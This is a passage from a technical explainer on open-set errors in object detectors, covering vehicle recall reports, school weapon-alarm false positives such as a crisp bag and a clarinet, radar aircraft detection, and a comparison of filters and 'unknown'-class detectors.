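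The likely reason is geometric. A single camera can estimate an object's distance from the point where it seems to touch the road, because more distant points on a flat road appear higher in the picture. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away is mid-hop, with its feet 0.4 metres off the ground. A line from the camera through the feet meets the road 42 metres away, so the estimate is 12 metres too long.

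These accounts contain no sign that the system labelled a kangaroo as another animal or a person, so they are not evidence of an open-set error. The documented problems are unreliable detection and a wrong distance. Adding "kangaroo" to the class list could make detection more reliable, but the system would still estimate distance as if the animal's feet were on the ground.

### What recall reports reveal

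Companies that recall driving software in the United States file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Several recent reports involve unusual objects or situations, but they seldom include the class the software assigned to an object.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software for 1,212 driverless vehicles, after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The regulator had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the objects. That could mean the software missed a chain, mistook a gate for something else, or identified a barrier correctly but failed to avoid it. Waymo left the form's field for the cause as "not reported". Some of these collisions may have involved open-set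 errors, but the report doesn't establish that any did.

Two reports from Zoox, another robotaxi company, describe missed detections. In June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software on 105 vehicles might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. A year earlier, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) warned that a stopped vehicle might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Neither report describes an object assigned to the wrong class, and the second concerns a person in an unusual position, though any driving system has to recognise people.

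An earlier Uber crash is another possible example of an open-set error. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. The test vehicle struck something in only two of them, and in one of these it hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that partly blocked its lane. The NTSB does not report how the system classified the bollard, so the system may instead have missed the object or made a planning mistake.

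None of these official records establishes that an open-set error caused a crash. That is weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because only the Tempe investigation published the class the software assigned at each moment. Without such a log, an investigator cannot tell a mislabelled gate from one the software never detected.

### Tests with unusual objects on the road

Researchers can separate these failures in experiments because they know where every unknown object is. Yan and colleagues list four camera-based datasets among those that advanced this work: Lost and Found, Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly and CODA, a 2022 collection of unusual road situations. Newer studies measure more directly whether a detector finds each object.

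Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector descended from DETR on the known classes of NuImages, a street-photo dataset, and ran it on three collections of unusual road objects. They ignored the class names and counted how many unknown objects had a matching box. Since this detector could assign only known classes, every match was also an open-set error. They compared this detector with VOS, the method of Du and colleagues, and with their own method, SynOE-OD, which adds a class for unknown objects.

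| Test set | Unknown objects | Boxed by the ordinary detector | Boxed by VOS | Found by SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% |

On the first two sets, the ordinary detector missed more than 70% of the unknown objects. RoadObstacle consists mostly of small objects scattered on the road, seen from a forward-facing camera. The main danger with such debris seems to be that the detector draws no box around it. This fits the low error rates that Montoya and colleagues measured for most detectors trained on BDD100K.

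RoadAnomaly shows the opposite pattern, with the ordinary detector labeling three in five unknown objects as a known class. Its photographs come from the web and include flocks of sheep and other groups of obstacles. Many of these objects may be larger in the picture, or look more like a known class, than a box on a distant road. The detector also produced 6,772 bounding boxes that matched no unknown object, but some of these may have been on real cars and people, because the test counted every bounding box as a detection of an unknown object.

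An experiment in *Beyond Known Objects* suggests why boxes go missing. It measured the distance between the confidence scores that an unmodified Deformable DETR gave to different regions of everyday photographs. The distance was 0.530 between background and known objects, but only 0.126 between background and unknown objects. A threshold high enough to remove most of the background will therefore also remove many unknown objects.

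#### Teaching a detector to report unknown objects

SynOE-OD creates its own training examples. Ilyas and colleagues used a language model to list objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to paint them into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a known object. For instance, a penguin might replace a car. The generator sometimes painted another car instead, or nothing at all, so they used a text-prompted detector to check each edit and correct the box and label. The resulting dataset has 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial unknown objects and 82,197 known ones.

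The extra training Wu and colleagues used aimed to make the detector ignore objects it would otherwise label wrongly. SynOE-OD instead teaches the detector to draw a box around such an object and call it "unknown", which suits a vehicle better if the later software can use that label.

Accuracy on known classes fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6% mAP. False alarms are a larger obstacle. On RoadObstacle, 471 of the 945 boxes that SynOE-OD labelled "unknown" matched no unknown object, and on LostAndFound two thirds matched none. A vehicle that braked for each of them would also be unsafe. Lower-scoring boxes probably account for many of these mistakes, so a stricter threshold should help, but the detector would then find fewer unknown objects. The published counts don't show whether the remaining 14.8% of objects on RoadObstacle had no box or were still labelled as a known class.

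#### Lidar data can have wrong classes too

Yan and colleagues extended the test to lidar. Their vehicle carried six cameras and a 128-beam lidar, and recorded 12,661 frames by day and night and in rain and snow. They trained models on scenes without unknown obstacles, then tested them in other places that contained such obstacles. The models assign each measured point one of 19 known classes, so they can mislabel a ladder even when the lidar has measured its position correctly.

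The obstacles also provide little data. In the scenes with unknown objects, annotators marked about 1.5 million points on them across 8,037 frames, or roughly 190 per frame. Yan and colleagues conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current programs, and that good accuracy on known classes does not ensure good results on unknown ones.

### Detecting occupied space whatever the class

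The main safeguard is to check whether a space is occupied without first having to identify what occupies it. A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times its return. A delay of a third of a microsecond means the pulse hit something 50 metres away, whether a horse, a truck or a sofa. Radar does the same with radio waves but gives a coarser picture of the object's shape.

A common way to combine such measurements is an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the vehicle into cells and estimates the probability that each is occupied. For every new measurement, the program updates a cell's score:

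L_new = L_old + log(p / (1 − p))

L is the logarithm of the odds that the cell is occupied, and p is the probability that it is occupied given the new measurement alone. If a cell starts at 50% and three independent measurements each give 70%, the combined probability is 93%. An occupancy network is a neural network that estimates directly which cells are occupied, often from camera images. It can mark space as occupied without identifying the object there, but it may still miss shapes unlike those in its training data.

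A working occupancy grid marks the horse's space in the lane as occupied even if the detector labels the horse "pedestrian" or misses it. *Beyond Known Objects* notes that deployed vehicles often rely on overlapping sensors and cautious fallbacks, such as an emergency stop, instead of trying to recognise unknown objects. After the Tempe crash, Uber adopted such a safeguard by leaving Volvo's emergency braking on. Before the crash, Uber's software had disabled it, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere.

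#### How will the object move?

An occupied cell shows where something is now. If the horse is already running, the software can track the group of cells and extend its path, but if the horse is standing at the roadside, the cells look much like those of a parked trailer. Uber's software assumed that "other" objects would stay where they were.

The most cautious assumption is that any unknown object could move in any direction at high speed. In the earlier example, an object able to move at 8 metres per second could be anywhere within 23 metres of its starting point by the time the vehicle arrived. A vehicle that stayed that far from every bin it could not identify could hardly drive down a street. Even a broad class such as "animal" would help, because it separates things that may bolt from those that will not.

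Recognising a vehicle does not guarantee a good prediction of its motion either. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix collided with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion.

#### Can the vehicle drive over it?

An empty plastic bag and a block of concrete can occupy the same cells in an occupancy grid. Stopping suddenly for the bag could cause a rear-end collision, while driving over the concrete could wreck the vehicle, so the software needs to estimate how much harm hitting the object would do.

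In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. There were no passengers or injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists the conditions under which such a collision could happen. One was that the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably a low estimate of the harm from hitting it. Others were that the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, and that nothing else nearby would have made the vehicle steer away.

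Waymo does not report what class the software gave the pole, so this case can't count as an open-set error. The perception system evidently detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. Marking the space as occupied would not have corrected that score. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps.

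## Which other uses are exposed, and what sets the cost?

An automated vehicle often has to act on a wrong label before anyone can correct it. A wrong label from a weapon detector on a security camera should do much less harm, because the alarm usually goes to a person first. But police still rushed to two American schools in late 2025 after detectors labelled a bag of crisps at one and a clarinet at the other as weapons.

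### The bag of crisps

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, connect their security cameras to Gun Detect, a program from the company Omnilert that searches video for objects resembling firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), if the software scores an object above a set threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the image. They forward suspicious images to the school system, whose safety staff cancel the alert or call the police.

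On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School who had been eating crisps was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice. The software flagged something in his hand and, according to a lawsuit he and three other students filed in November 2026, gave a 90% probability that it was a gun. Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what happened next.

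| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Police handcuffed and searched the student, then found the crisp bag on the ground. He said an officer had pointed a gun at him, according to Tsui and Sottile's CNN report, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

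The principal did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education that The Baltimore Banner reported in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Enlarging an image on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

Omnilert told CNN that the process "functioned as intended". That is fair for the school system's review, which took two minutes and reached the right answer, but harder to accept for the whole process, because Omnilert's staff had already let the image through and a cancelled alert still brought armed police.

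### The clarinet

On 9 December 2025, a program from the company ZeroEyes flagged a person at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Human reviewers confirmed the supposed threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* summarises the police report as described by The Washington Post. The alert was for a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument.

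A student's clarinet was mistaken for a weapon and triggered a code red at Oviedo Middle School. The school district said the student had held it like a rifle (99.1 WQIK, *Oviedo Middle School Code Red Triggered After Clarinet Mistaken For Weapon*, 2025).

The reviewers had already approved the image that revealed the mistake. A person checking an alarm sees the same few pixels as the software and knows that the software reported a gun. The reviewer also has good reason to forward a doubtful case, since dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths. Human review therefore probably catches fewer errors than a second, independent look at the object would.

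### Were these open-set errors?

The alarms over the crisp bag and the clarinet were probably open-set errors, but outsiders don't know enough to be sure. If the detectors had only weapon classes, neither had a correct label for its object, and both alarms were open-set errors in the wider sense. If the developers had included crisp bags in the training images as background, the bag was a known unknown, and the alarm would count as an ordinary mistake under the stricter scheme of Miller and colleagues. If one of the detectors had a class for musical instruments or phones, its error could have been a confusion between known classes.

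Accounts of what triggered the Baltimore alert also differ. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general concluded that the bag alone did not trigger the alert, and pointed to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

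These explanations are compatible, because a box around a small object usually includes the hand holding it. A detector trained mostly on pictures of people holding guns could learn the grip as part of the class, as the detector in an earlier example may have learned foliage as part of "bird". Many harmless objects would then resemble a gun when held in a certain way.

### Why most weapon alarms are false

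Guns are so rare in schools that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network of cameras sees 1,000,000 harmless handheld objects and 10 guns in a year. The detector wrongly flags 1 harmless object in 10,000 and finds 90% of the guns. It raises 100 false alarms and 9 true ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are for a gun. In general,

P(gun given an alarm) = dG / (dG + fH)

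where G is the number of guns, H the number of harmless objects, d the share of guns detected and f the share of harmless objects flagged. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce f to about 1 in 111,000.

This is why a score of 90% does not mean that nine out of ten such alarms are for guns. For that, the developer would have had to adjust the scores on footage in which guns were as rare as they are in schools.

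The real figures from Baltimore County are much lower than 8%. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring dismissed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags required one. Some of the other flags were not software errors, because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

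#### A new type of object

The false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over the objects people carried when it was measured. Suppose a new style of water bottle becomes popular and makes up 5,000 of the million harmless sightings, and the detector, which was never trained on it, flags 1 in 50 of these bottles.

| | Before the bottle | After the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from familiar objects | 100 | 99.5 |
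| False alarms from the bottle | 0 | 100 |
| True alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Share of alarms that are for a gun | 8.3% | 4.3% |

An object that makes up 0.5% of the sightings has doubled the number of false alarms. The detector hasn't changed, so it would do as well as before on the original test images. The developer could probably correct the error by adding a modest number of bottle photographs labelled as background, as Wu and colleagues did with horses, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

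#### False alarms against missed guns

Raising the confidence threshold would remove some false alarms but also make the detector miss more guns. Omnilert faces a lawsuit over that failure too. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software was running and did not detect the gunman's pistol, though no court has established this.

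A simple rule shows how the two costs determine when to act. If p is the true probability of a gun, C_miss the cost of ignoring a real one and C_false the cost of acting on a harmless object, then acting is worthwhile when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

If ignoring a gun is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary image review, any probability of a gun above 0.1% justifies the review. Sending armed officers to confront an unarmed teenager is far more dangerous than reviewing an image. If ignoring a gun is only 10 times as harmful as that confrontation, the probability must exceed 9% to justify sending officers. (Both ratios are invented.) At 8%, an alarm from the worked example would justify a review but not an armed response. A low threshold can therefore be reasonable for the software, as long as the threshold for calling the police is much higher.

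Open-set errors make this rule unreliable when someone uses the detector's confidence as p. A crisp bag may get a confidence of 0.90 when the true probability is zero.

### Household robots

A home contains thousands of kinds of object, and the owner keeps bringing in new ones. Miller and colleagues counted thousands of open-set errors in computer-rendered rooms, which are a reasonable model of what a household or service robot would see.

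The harm from such an error depends on what the robot does next. If it only lists what is in the room, the owner can correct the list. If it mistakes a glass vase for a plastic bottle and picks it up with the force it uses for bottles, it may break the vase. But a slow robot, unlike a car, can often stop and ask, or look again from another side.

### Aircraft in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a single picture from echoes that a satellite collects along its path, and it works at night and through cloud. Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), in *OSAD*, used 57 large radar images from a Chinese satellite, in which experts had labelled eight types of aircraft. They trained detectors on five types and added the other three to the test one at a time.

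| Unknown types in the test | Faster R-CNN: mAP on known types | Faster R-CNN: open-set errors | OSAD: open-set errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 35 | 32 |
| 2 | 95.5% | 55 | 32 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 96 | 59 |

Faster R-CNN recognised the five known types almost perfectly but also labelled dozens of other aircraft as those types. The error counts rise partly because each step also added more images. Xiao and colleagues' method, OSAD, stores an average set of features for each known type and labels an aircraft "unknown" if its features are too far from every average. With three unknown types, it made 39% fewer errors than Faster R-CNN, but its average precision on the unknown aircraft was only 12%.

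An airfield is a much simpler scene than a living room, but an unlisted aircraft is hard to tell from the listed ones because it also has wings, a fuselage and a tail, and the images have a resolution of only one metre. An analyst who relied on the labels could count a new type of aircraft as a familiar one and miss its arrival, as an ecologist might miss an unlisted deer.

### Deliberate misuse

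Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also cause confident false detections without altering an image or having access to the training data. An ordinary object that the detector happens to mislabel may be enough. Unlike the adversarial inputs described earlier, such an object doesn't have to be specially constructed. The camera records it correctly, so a check for manipulated images would not catch the attack.

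In a school, someone could use this to interrupt lessons or bring armed police to a particular place. Repeated false alarms might also make staff slower to believe a real alarm. The attack works only if the human reviewers make the same mistake as the software or forward the alert out of caution, so careful review makes the attack harder.

### Five factors that set the cost

The cases differ in how many unlisted objects appear, how often the detector mislabels them and what happens afterwards. A rough formula for the yearly cost of open-set errors combines these:

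cost = N × e × a × (1 − r) × C

N is the number of unlisted objects the camera captures in a year, and e is the share that the detector labels as a known class. Of those labels, a is the share that would trigger an action, and r is the share of these actions that a person stops in time. C is the average harm from an action that goes ahead.

In the worked example, N is 1,000,000 and e is 1 in 10,000, which gives 100 false alarms a year. If the police respond to every alarm that reviewers don't stop, and reviewers stop 96% of the false ones, the police still respond to four false alarms a year. The new water bottle raises that to eight, or to 20 if reviewers grow tired of bottles and stop only 90% of the false alarms.

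N depends mainly on how varied the scene is, and e on how closely the unlisted objects resemble the listed ones. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, most detectors mislabelled near unknowns at least about twice as often as far ones. The harm from missing a listed object also affects e, although it isn't in the formula. Where a miss would be disastrous, developers set a low confidence threshold, so more unlisted objects pass it.

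| Use | Variety of unlisted objects | Resemblance to listed objects | What the label triggers | False alarm or miss | Can a person check in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon alarms | Very high: anything people carry | Depends on shape and grip | Lockdown or armed police | A miss can cost lives, but false alarms are far more common and can be dangerous | Yes, within minutes, if a cancellation reaches everyone |
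| Camera traps | Moderate: the animals of a region | Often very close | An entry in a survey | False records matter most for rare species, misses for new arrivals | Yes, within weeks or months, if anyone looks |
| Vehicles | Very high: anything on or near a road | Mostly distant, sometimes close | A predicted path, then braking or steering | A miss is usually worse, but needless hard braking is also dangerous | Rarely |
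| Factory line with fixed parts | Low: debris or a wrong part | Can be very close | Sorting or assembly | Usually a wasted part or a stopped line, unless a faulty product leaves the factory | Usually, before delivery |

The factory is the least exposed because its managers control what reaches the camera. That advantage disappears if a supplier sends a slightly different screw and nobody updates the detector, since the new screw would look almost the same as the old one.

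A school cannot control what students carry, so it has more to gain from improving how people check alerts. After finding that 15 people had received the Kenwood alert, the inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format, and that senior staff and police train together on the procedure twice a year.

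## How many of these errors can be filtered out?

A filter is meant to remove wrong labels before anyone acts on them. It computes a score for each box and rejects the box as unknown if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. In a November 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues, the best filter rejected 56% of the boxes on unknown objects from COCO for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, and 76% for one trained on BDD100K. It also rejected 5% of the boxes on ordinary test images, and many of those boxes were presumably correct.

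### The price of a higher threshold

The simplest filter is a higher confidence threshold, but it also removes correct detections. In 2021, Miller and colleagues measured this loss on a Faster R-CNN trained on 15 of the 20 VOC classes. When they raised the threshold until only 5% of the detector's original open-set errors remained, 47.2% of its correct detections were left. For RetinaNet, the figure was 31.8%.

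Filtering out these errors also removes many correct detections because the two have overlapping scores. A sheep labeled "cow" with a confidence of 0.98 passes any threshold that keeps a real cow scored at 0.95. The table shows the share of Faster R-CNN's correct detections that each filter kept.

| Filter | 20% of open-set errors remain | 10% remain | 5% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 75.6% | 61.7% | 47.2% |
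| Average confidence of five detectors | 76.3% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| GMM-Det | 89.0% | 79.1% | 70.2% |

In the same paper, the standard Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 74.1% on test images without unknown objects and 53.9% on the full test set, which included them. For the second figure, Miller and colleagues first filtered the detections until a fifth of the open-set errors remained, which also removed about a quarter of the correct detections. The 20-point drop therefore reflects both the remaining errors and the lost correct detections, and does not measure the damage that unknown objects do to an unfiltered detector.

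### GMM-Det

The third filter in the table, GMM-Det, uses the raw scores for all the classes instead of only the highest confidence. With 15 known classes, each box has 15 raw scores, which define a point in a 15-dimensional space. The point for an unknown object may lie far from the points for real horses or cows, even when the detector's confidence is just as high.

The method starts during training. For each class y, the developers fix a centre c_y, which has the value α in position y and −α in every other position. They then add the distance from this centre to the usual classification loss:

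loss = L_cls + λ ‖l − c_y‖

Here l is the list of raw scores, y is the correct class, and λ is a small weight (0.1 for VOC). This "anchor loss" pulls the raw scores of each class into a cluster.

After training, the developers collect the raw scores of correct, confident detections from the training images. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the points of each class c:

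p_c(l) = Σ_j π_j N(l; μ_j, Σ_j)

Cloud j has weight π_j, centre μ_j and shape Σ_j. Several clouds fit a class better than one, probably because a horse seen from the side produces different scores from a distant horse seen head-on. When Miller and colleagues used a single round cloud per class, the filter performed much worse.

For each box, GMM-Det computes the logarithm of p_c(l) for every known class and rejects the box if all the values are below a cut-off. In the earlier example, a zebra had a raw "horse" score of 5 and a real horse had 9, yet softmax could give both a confidence of 0.998. GMM-Det could reject this zebra if real horses rarely score as low as 5.

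At the strictest setting, GMM-Det kept 70.2% of the correct detections and added about 3 milliseconds to the 36 that Faster R-CNN needed per image. The researchers chose the settings in the table using test images in which they knew which objects were unknown. For developers without such images, Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off using known objects that the detector mislabels, but a cut-off that removes 95% of those may remove a different share of the real unknowns.

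### Running the detector several times

Another family of filters looks for disagreement between repeated predictions. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, normally only during training. In their 2017 experiment, Miller and colleagues left it on while the detector was in use and ran the one-stage detector SSD up to 42 times on each image. They grouped boxes that overlapped almost perfectly and averaged their class probabilities into a list q. They then computed its entropy:

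H(q) = −Σ q_c log q_c

The entropy is close to 0 if every run gives "horse" a probability near 1, and 0.69 if half the runs predict "horse" and half predict "cow". The filter rejects boxes with high entropy.

The result depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. Miller and colleagues measured overall accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They compared each version with the ordinary detector twice, first at cut-offs that gave both the same F1, and then at the cut-off that gave each version its highest F1.

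| Version | Errors at the ordinary detector's F1 | Errors at the version's highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 18,331 | 18,331 |
| SSD with dropout, 10 runs | 8,225 | 20,991 |
| SSD with dropout, 42 runs | 9,256 | 32,034 |

Repeated runs found more objects of every kind. With 42 runs at the highest F1, recall rose from 16.5% to 27.8%, but open-set errors rose by three quarters. Dropout therefore reduced these errors only when the developer gave up the extra recall. Applying the entropy test to a single ordinary run reduced the errors to 12,638 and slightly improved F1, so part of the benefit did not require dropout.

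Dhamija and colleagues found the opposite with Faster R-CNN. Dropout made its results on unknown objects worse. A comparison by Joseph also suggests this. When the test included equal numbers of VOC images and COCO images with unknown objects, the mAP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN fell from 81.9% to 77.1%. With dropout sampling, mAP started lower and fell further, from 78.2% to 71.1%.

Both findings may be right, because the studies used different detectors and measures. By 2021, Miller and colleagues accepted that dropout can seriously harm Faster R-CNN, so they tested it only on RetinaNet. At the strictest setting, a method combining dropout with a different way of merging boxes kept 41.8% of RetinaNet's correct detections, compared with 31.8% for the confidence threshold.

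An ensemble replaces the random runs with several separately trained detectors. The five detectors in the first table did better than a single one at the strictest setting but hardly better at the loosest. They also reduced the speed from 28 images per second to 5. Disagreement can reveal an error only if the detectors make different mistakes, and these five may well all label a sheep as a cow because they learned from the same photographs.

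### The energy score

The energy score requires only one run and a small change to the formula. It adds up the exponentials of the raw scores, as softmax does, but doesn't divide one by the total:

E = −T log Σ exp(z_c / T)

The sum covers the known classes, and T is a constant, often 1. A strong response to any known class gives a low (very negative) energy, so the filter rejects boxes with high energy. Applied to the raw scores from the earlier example, the formula gives these values:

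| Region | Softmax for horse | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.998 | −9.0 |
| Zebra | 0.90 | −5.1 |
| Zebra, all scores 4 below the horse's | 0.998 | −5.0 |

The horse and the last zebra have the same softmax confidence but clearly different energies. On VOC and COCO, Lee and colleagues found that using the energy instead of the highest softmax probability reduced the share of unknown boxes that were accepted from 72% to 57%.

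When one class dominates, as in all three rows, the energy is almost exactly the negative of the highest raw score. A zebra with a raw "horse" score of 9 would therefore look as familiar as the horse. The energy score corrects a fault in the softmax formula, but it can't distinguish between objects that have the same raw scores.

### Distances and artificial unknowns

Distance scores use the detector's features, so they can reject an object that looks unusual even if its raw scores are high. PLUM applies one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, in the backbone. Another, the nearest-neighbour score, measures the distance to a nearby detection from the training images, such as the 100th closest, and makes no assumption about how each class's features are distributed.

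A developer can also create artificial unknown objects and train the detector to recognise them. VOS, the method of Du and colleagues, creates them as points in feature space, without making any pictures. During training, it fits a Gaussian cloud to the features of each known class, draws random points from the cloud and keeps the least likely ones as "virtual outliers". An extra loss then trains the detector to separate these points from real known objects by their energy:

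loss = L_detector + β L_outlier

L_detector is the ordinary loss, L_outlier penalises confusing the two groups, and β sets the weight of L_outlier. When the detector is running, the filter rejects boxes whose energy resembles that of the virtual outliers. These outliers lie at the edges of the known classes, so they are poor examples of a zebra whose features fall in the middle of the features of horses.

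SAFE, the small network that Wilson and colleagues trained to tell normal images from altered copies, leaves the detector unchanged. The altered copies serve as its artificial unknowns:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

J is the detector's error on image x, and the formula shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases this error. The method assumes that a real unknown object disturbs the features in much the same way as the altered pixels do.

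### How the filters compare now

Lee and colleagues compared these scores on Faster R-CNN detectors in November 2026. The table gives their results with unknown objects taken from COCO. Lower FPR95 and higher AUROC are better.

| Filter | FPR95, VOC | AUROC, VOC | FPR95, BDD100K | AUROC, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 72.0% | 83.2% | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| Energy | 57.4% | 83.6% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
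| Mahalanobis distance, late layer | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 88.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 60.3% | 84.7% | 42.5% | 90.1% |
| SAFE | 51.1% | 78.6% | 23.9% | 92.0% |
| VOS (retrained detector) | 46.4% | 89.6% | 45.9% | 86.5% |
| PLUM | 44.2% | 91.5% | 24.4% | 95.1% |

PLUM's FPR95 of 44% on VOC means that nearly half of the open-set errors still pass the filter, while the user loses 5% of the detections on known objects. (The benchmark counts every box on an ordinary test image as a known object, so some of the lost detections were wrong anyway.)

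At this setting, PLUM removes about 680 of the 1,216 boxes on images of unknown objects in the VOC test, but also about 860 of the 17,155 boxes on ordinary images. On BDD100K, it removes about 1,800 of the 2,382 boxes on unknown objects, but also about 10,300 boxes from ordinary street scenes. With an FPR95 of 44%, a filter removes more errors than known detections only if at least one box in 12 is on an unknown object. Where unknown objects are rarer, a developer may prefer a cut-off that removes fewer boxes, unless each error is much more harmful than a lost detection.

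The losses can also be uneven across PLUM's groups of boxes, which differ in size and in whether they touch the image edge. On BDD100K, Lee and colleagues compared the methods at cut-offs that rejected 5% of the boxes overall. In the worst-affected group, VOS rejected 67% of the boxes, the energy score 53% and PLUM 5.8%. In a driving system, a filter that looks acceptable on average could discard most of the correct detections of one size or position.

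SAFE's low FPR95 on BDD100K is the least trustworthy figure in the table. When Lee and colleagues placed boxes where the detector had found nothing, SAFE's AUROC was 43 points away from the 50 it should have been. SAFE evidently responds to differences between the datasets as well as to the objects.

The evidence on VOS is conflicting. Caldarella and colleagues found that its advantage disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check and found that its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. They used only known objects that the detector had labelled correctly, which may explain part of the difference.

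A filter's rank can also change with the detector. On Deformable DETR trained on VOC, VOS accepted 97% of the unknown boxes from COCO, while PLUM accepted 43%. The VOS figure comes from an earlier paper, but it suggests developers should test a filter on their own detector before relying on this ranking.

### Detectors with an "unknown" class

Filters can't find objects that the detector ignores, so researchers have built detectors that can output "unknown" as a class. Joseph et al. introduced an early one, ORE, in 2021 by extending Faster R-CNN.

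ORE has no labelled examples of unknown objects to train on, so it takes the candidate regions that do not overlap a labelled object and labels those with the highest objectness "unknown". An additional loss pulls the features of each class together and pushes those of different classes apart, treating "unknown" as one more class. Finally, ORE compares the energy of each box with the typical energies of known and unknown objects.

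In a test with the 20 VOC classes as the known classes, ORE reduced open-set errors from 13,396 to 8,234, while mAP stayed at about 56%. The remaining errors included a giraffe labelled "horse". A detector trained with labels for the unknown classes made 7,080 errors, so ORE came fairly close to what labels could achieve in this test. However, Joseph fitted the typical energies on a small set of images with labelled unknown objects, which a developer would not normally have. Without the energy step, ORE made 12,064 errors, so most of the reduction came from that step.

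#### Finding ignored objects

NAN-SPOT, a 2026 system from *Beyond Known Objects*, adds an objectness score to an unchanged Deformable DETR. It starts with the negative-aware norm, a number computed from the features z of a box:

NAN(z) = Σ |z_i| / (number of features above zero)

The value is high when a few features are strongly active. A small classifier combines this value with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. It learns to separate objects from background using about 400 images with labelled known and unknown objects, and training takes a minute or two.

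The system keeps the known label if the confidence is high. It reports "unknown" only if the confidence is low but the objectness is high. A zebra labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.90 therefore keeps that label, and the system mainly helps by finding objects that the detector would have ignored.

On 890 densely labelled COCO images, NAN-SPOT had a recall of 39.2% on unknown objects, averaged over several overlap requirements. Without the negative-aware norm, recall was 37.4%, so most of it comes from the other inputs. NAN-SPOT made 308 open-set errors, compared with 881 for the next best system. *Beyond Known Objects* does not give the count for the unmodified detector at the same threshold, so it is unclear how much the new score lowered the count.

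#### Two labels for one object

An "unknown" output can also lead to conflicting labels. A detector may label one box on a zebra "horse" and an overlapping one "unknown", with high confidence in both. The usual duplicate removal doesn't reliably resolve such conflicts.

OCSI-Net, the 2026 system from *Beyond Proposals*, makes one decision for the whole group. It links boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6, crops the area they cover, and passes the crop to a separate image model. From the resulting scores for the known classes, rescaled to a standard size, it computes

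r = log Σ exp(z_c)

This is the energy score with its sign reversed. If r is below a cut-off, the system deletes the group's known-class labels; otherwise, it deletes the "unknown" ones.

The table compares average precision on unknown objects in four tests. Each test defines unknown objects within a broad category, as Hosoya and colleagues proposed. The plain Faster R-CNN uses a simple rule based on the uncertainty of its class scores.

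| System | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| VOS | 16.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Faster R-CNN with a simple rule | 35.3% | 17.0% | 24.2% | 3.1% |
| FCOS | 41.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 4.4% |
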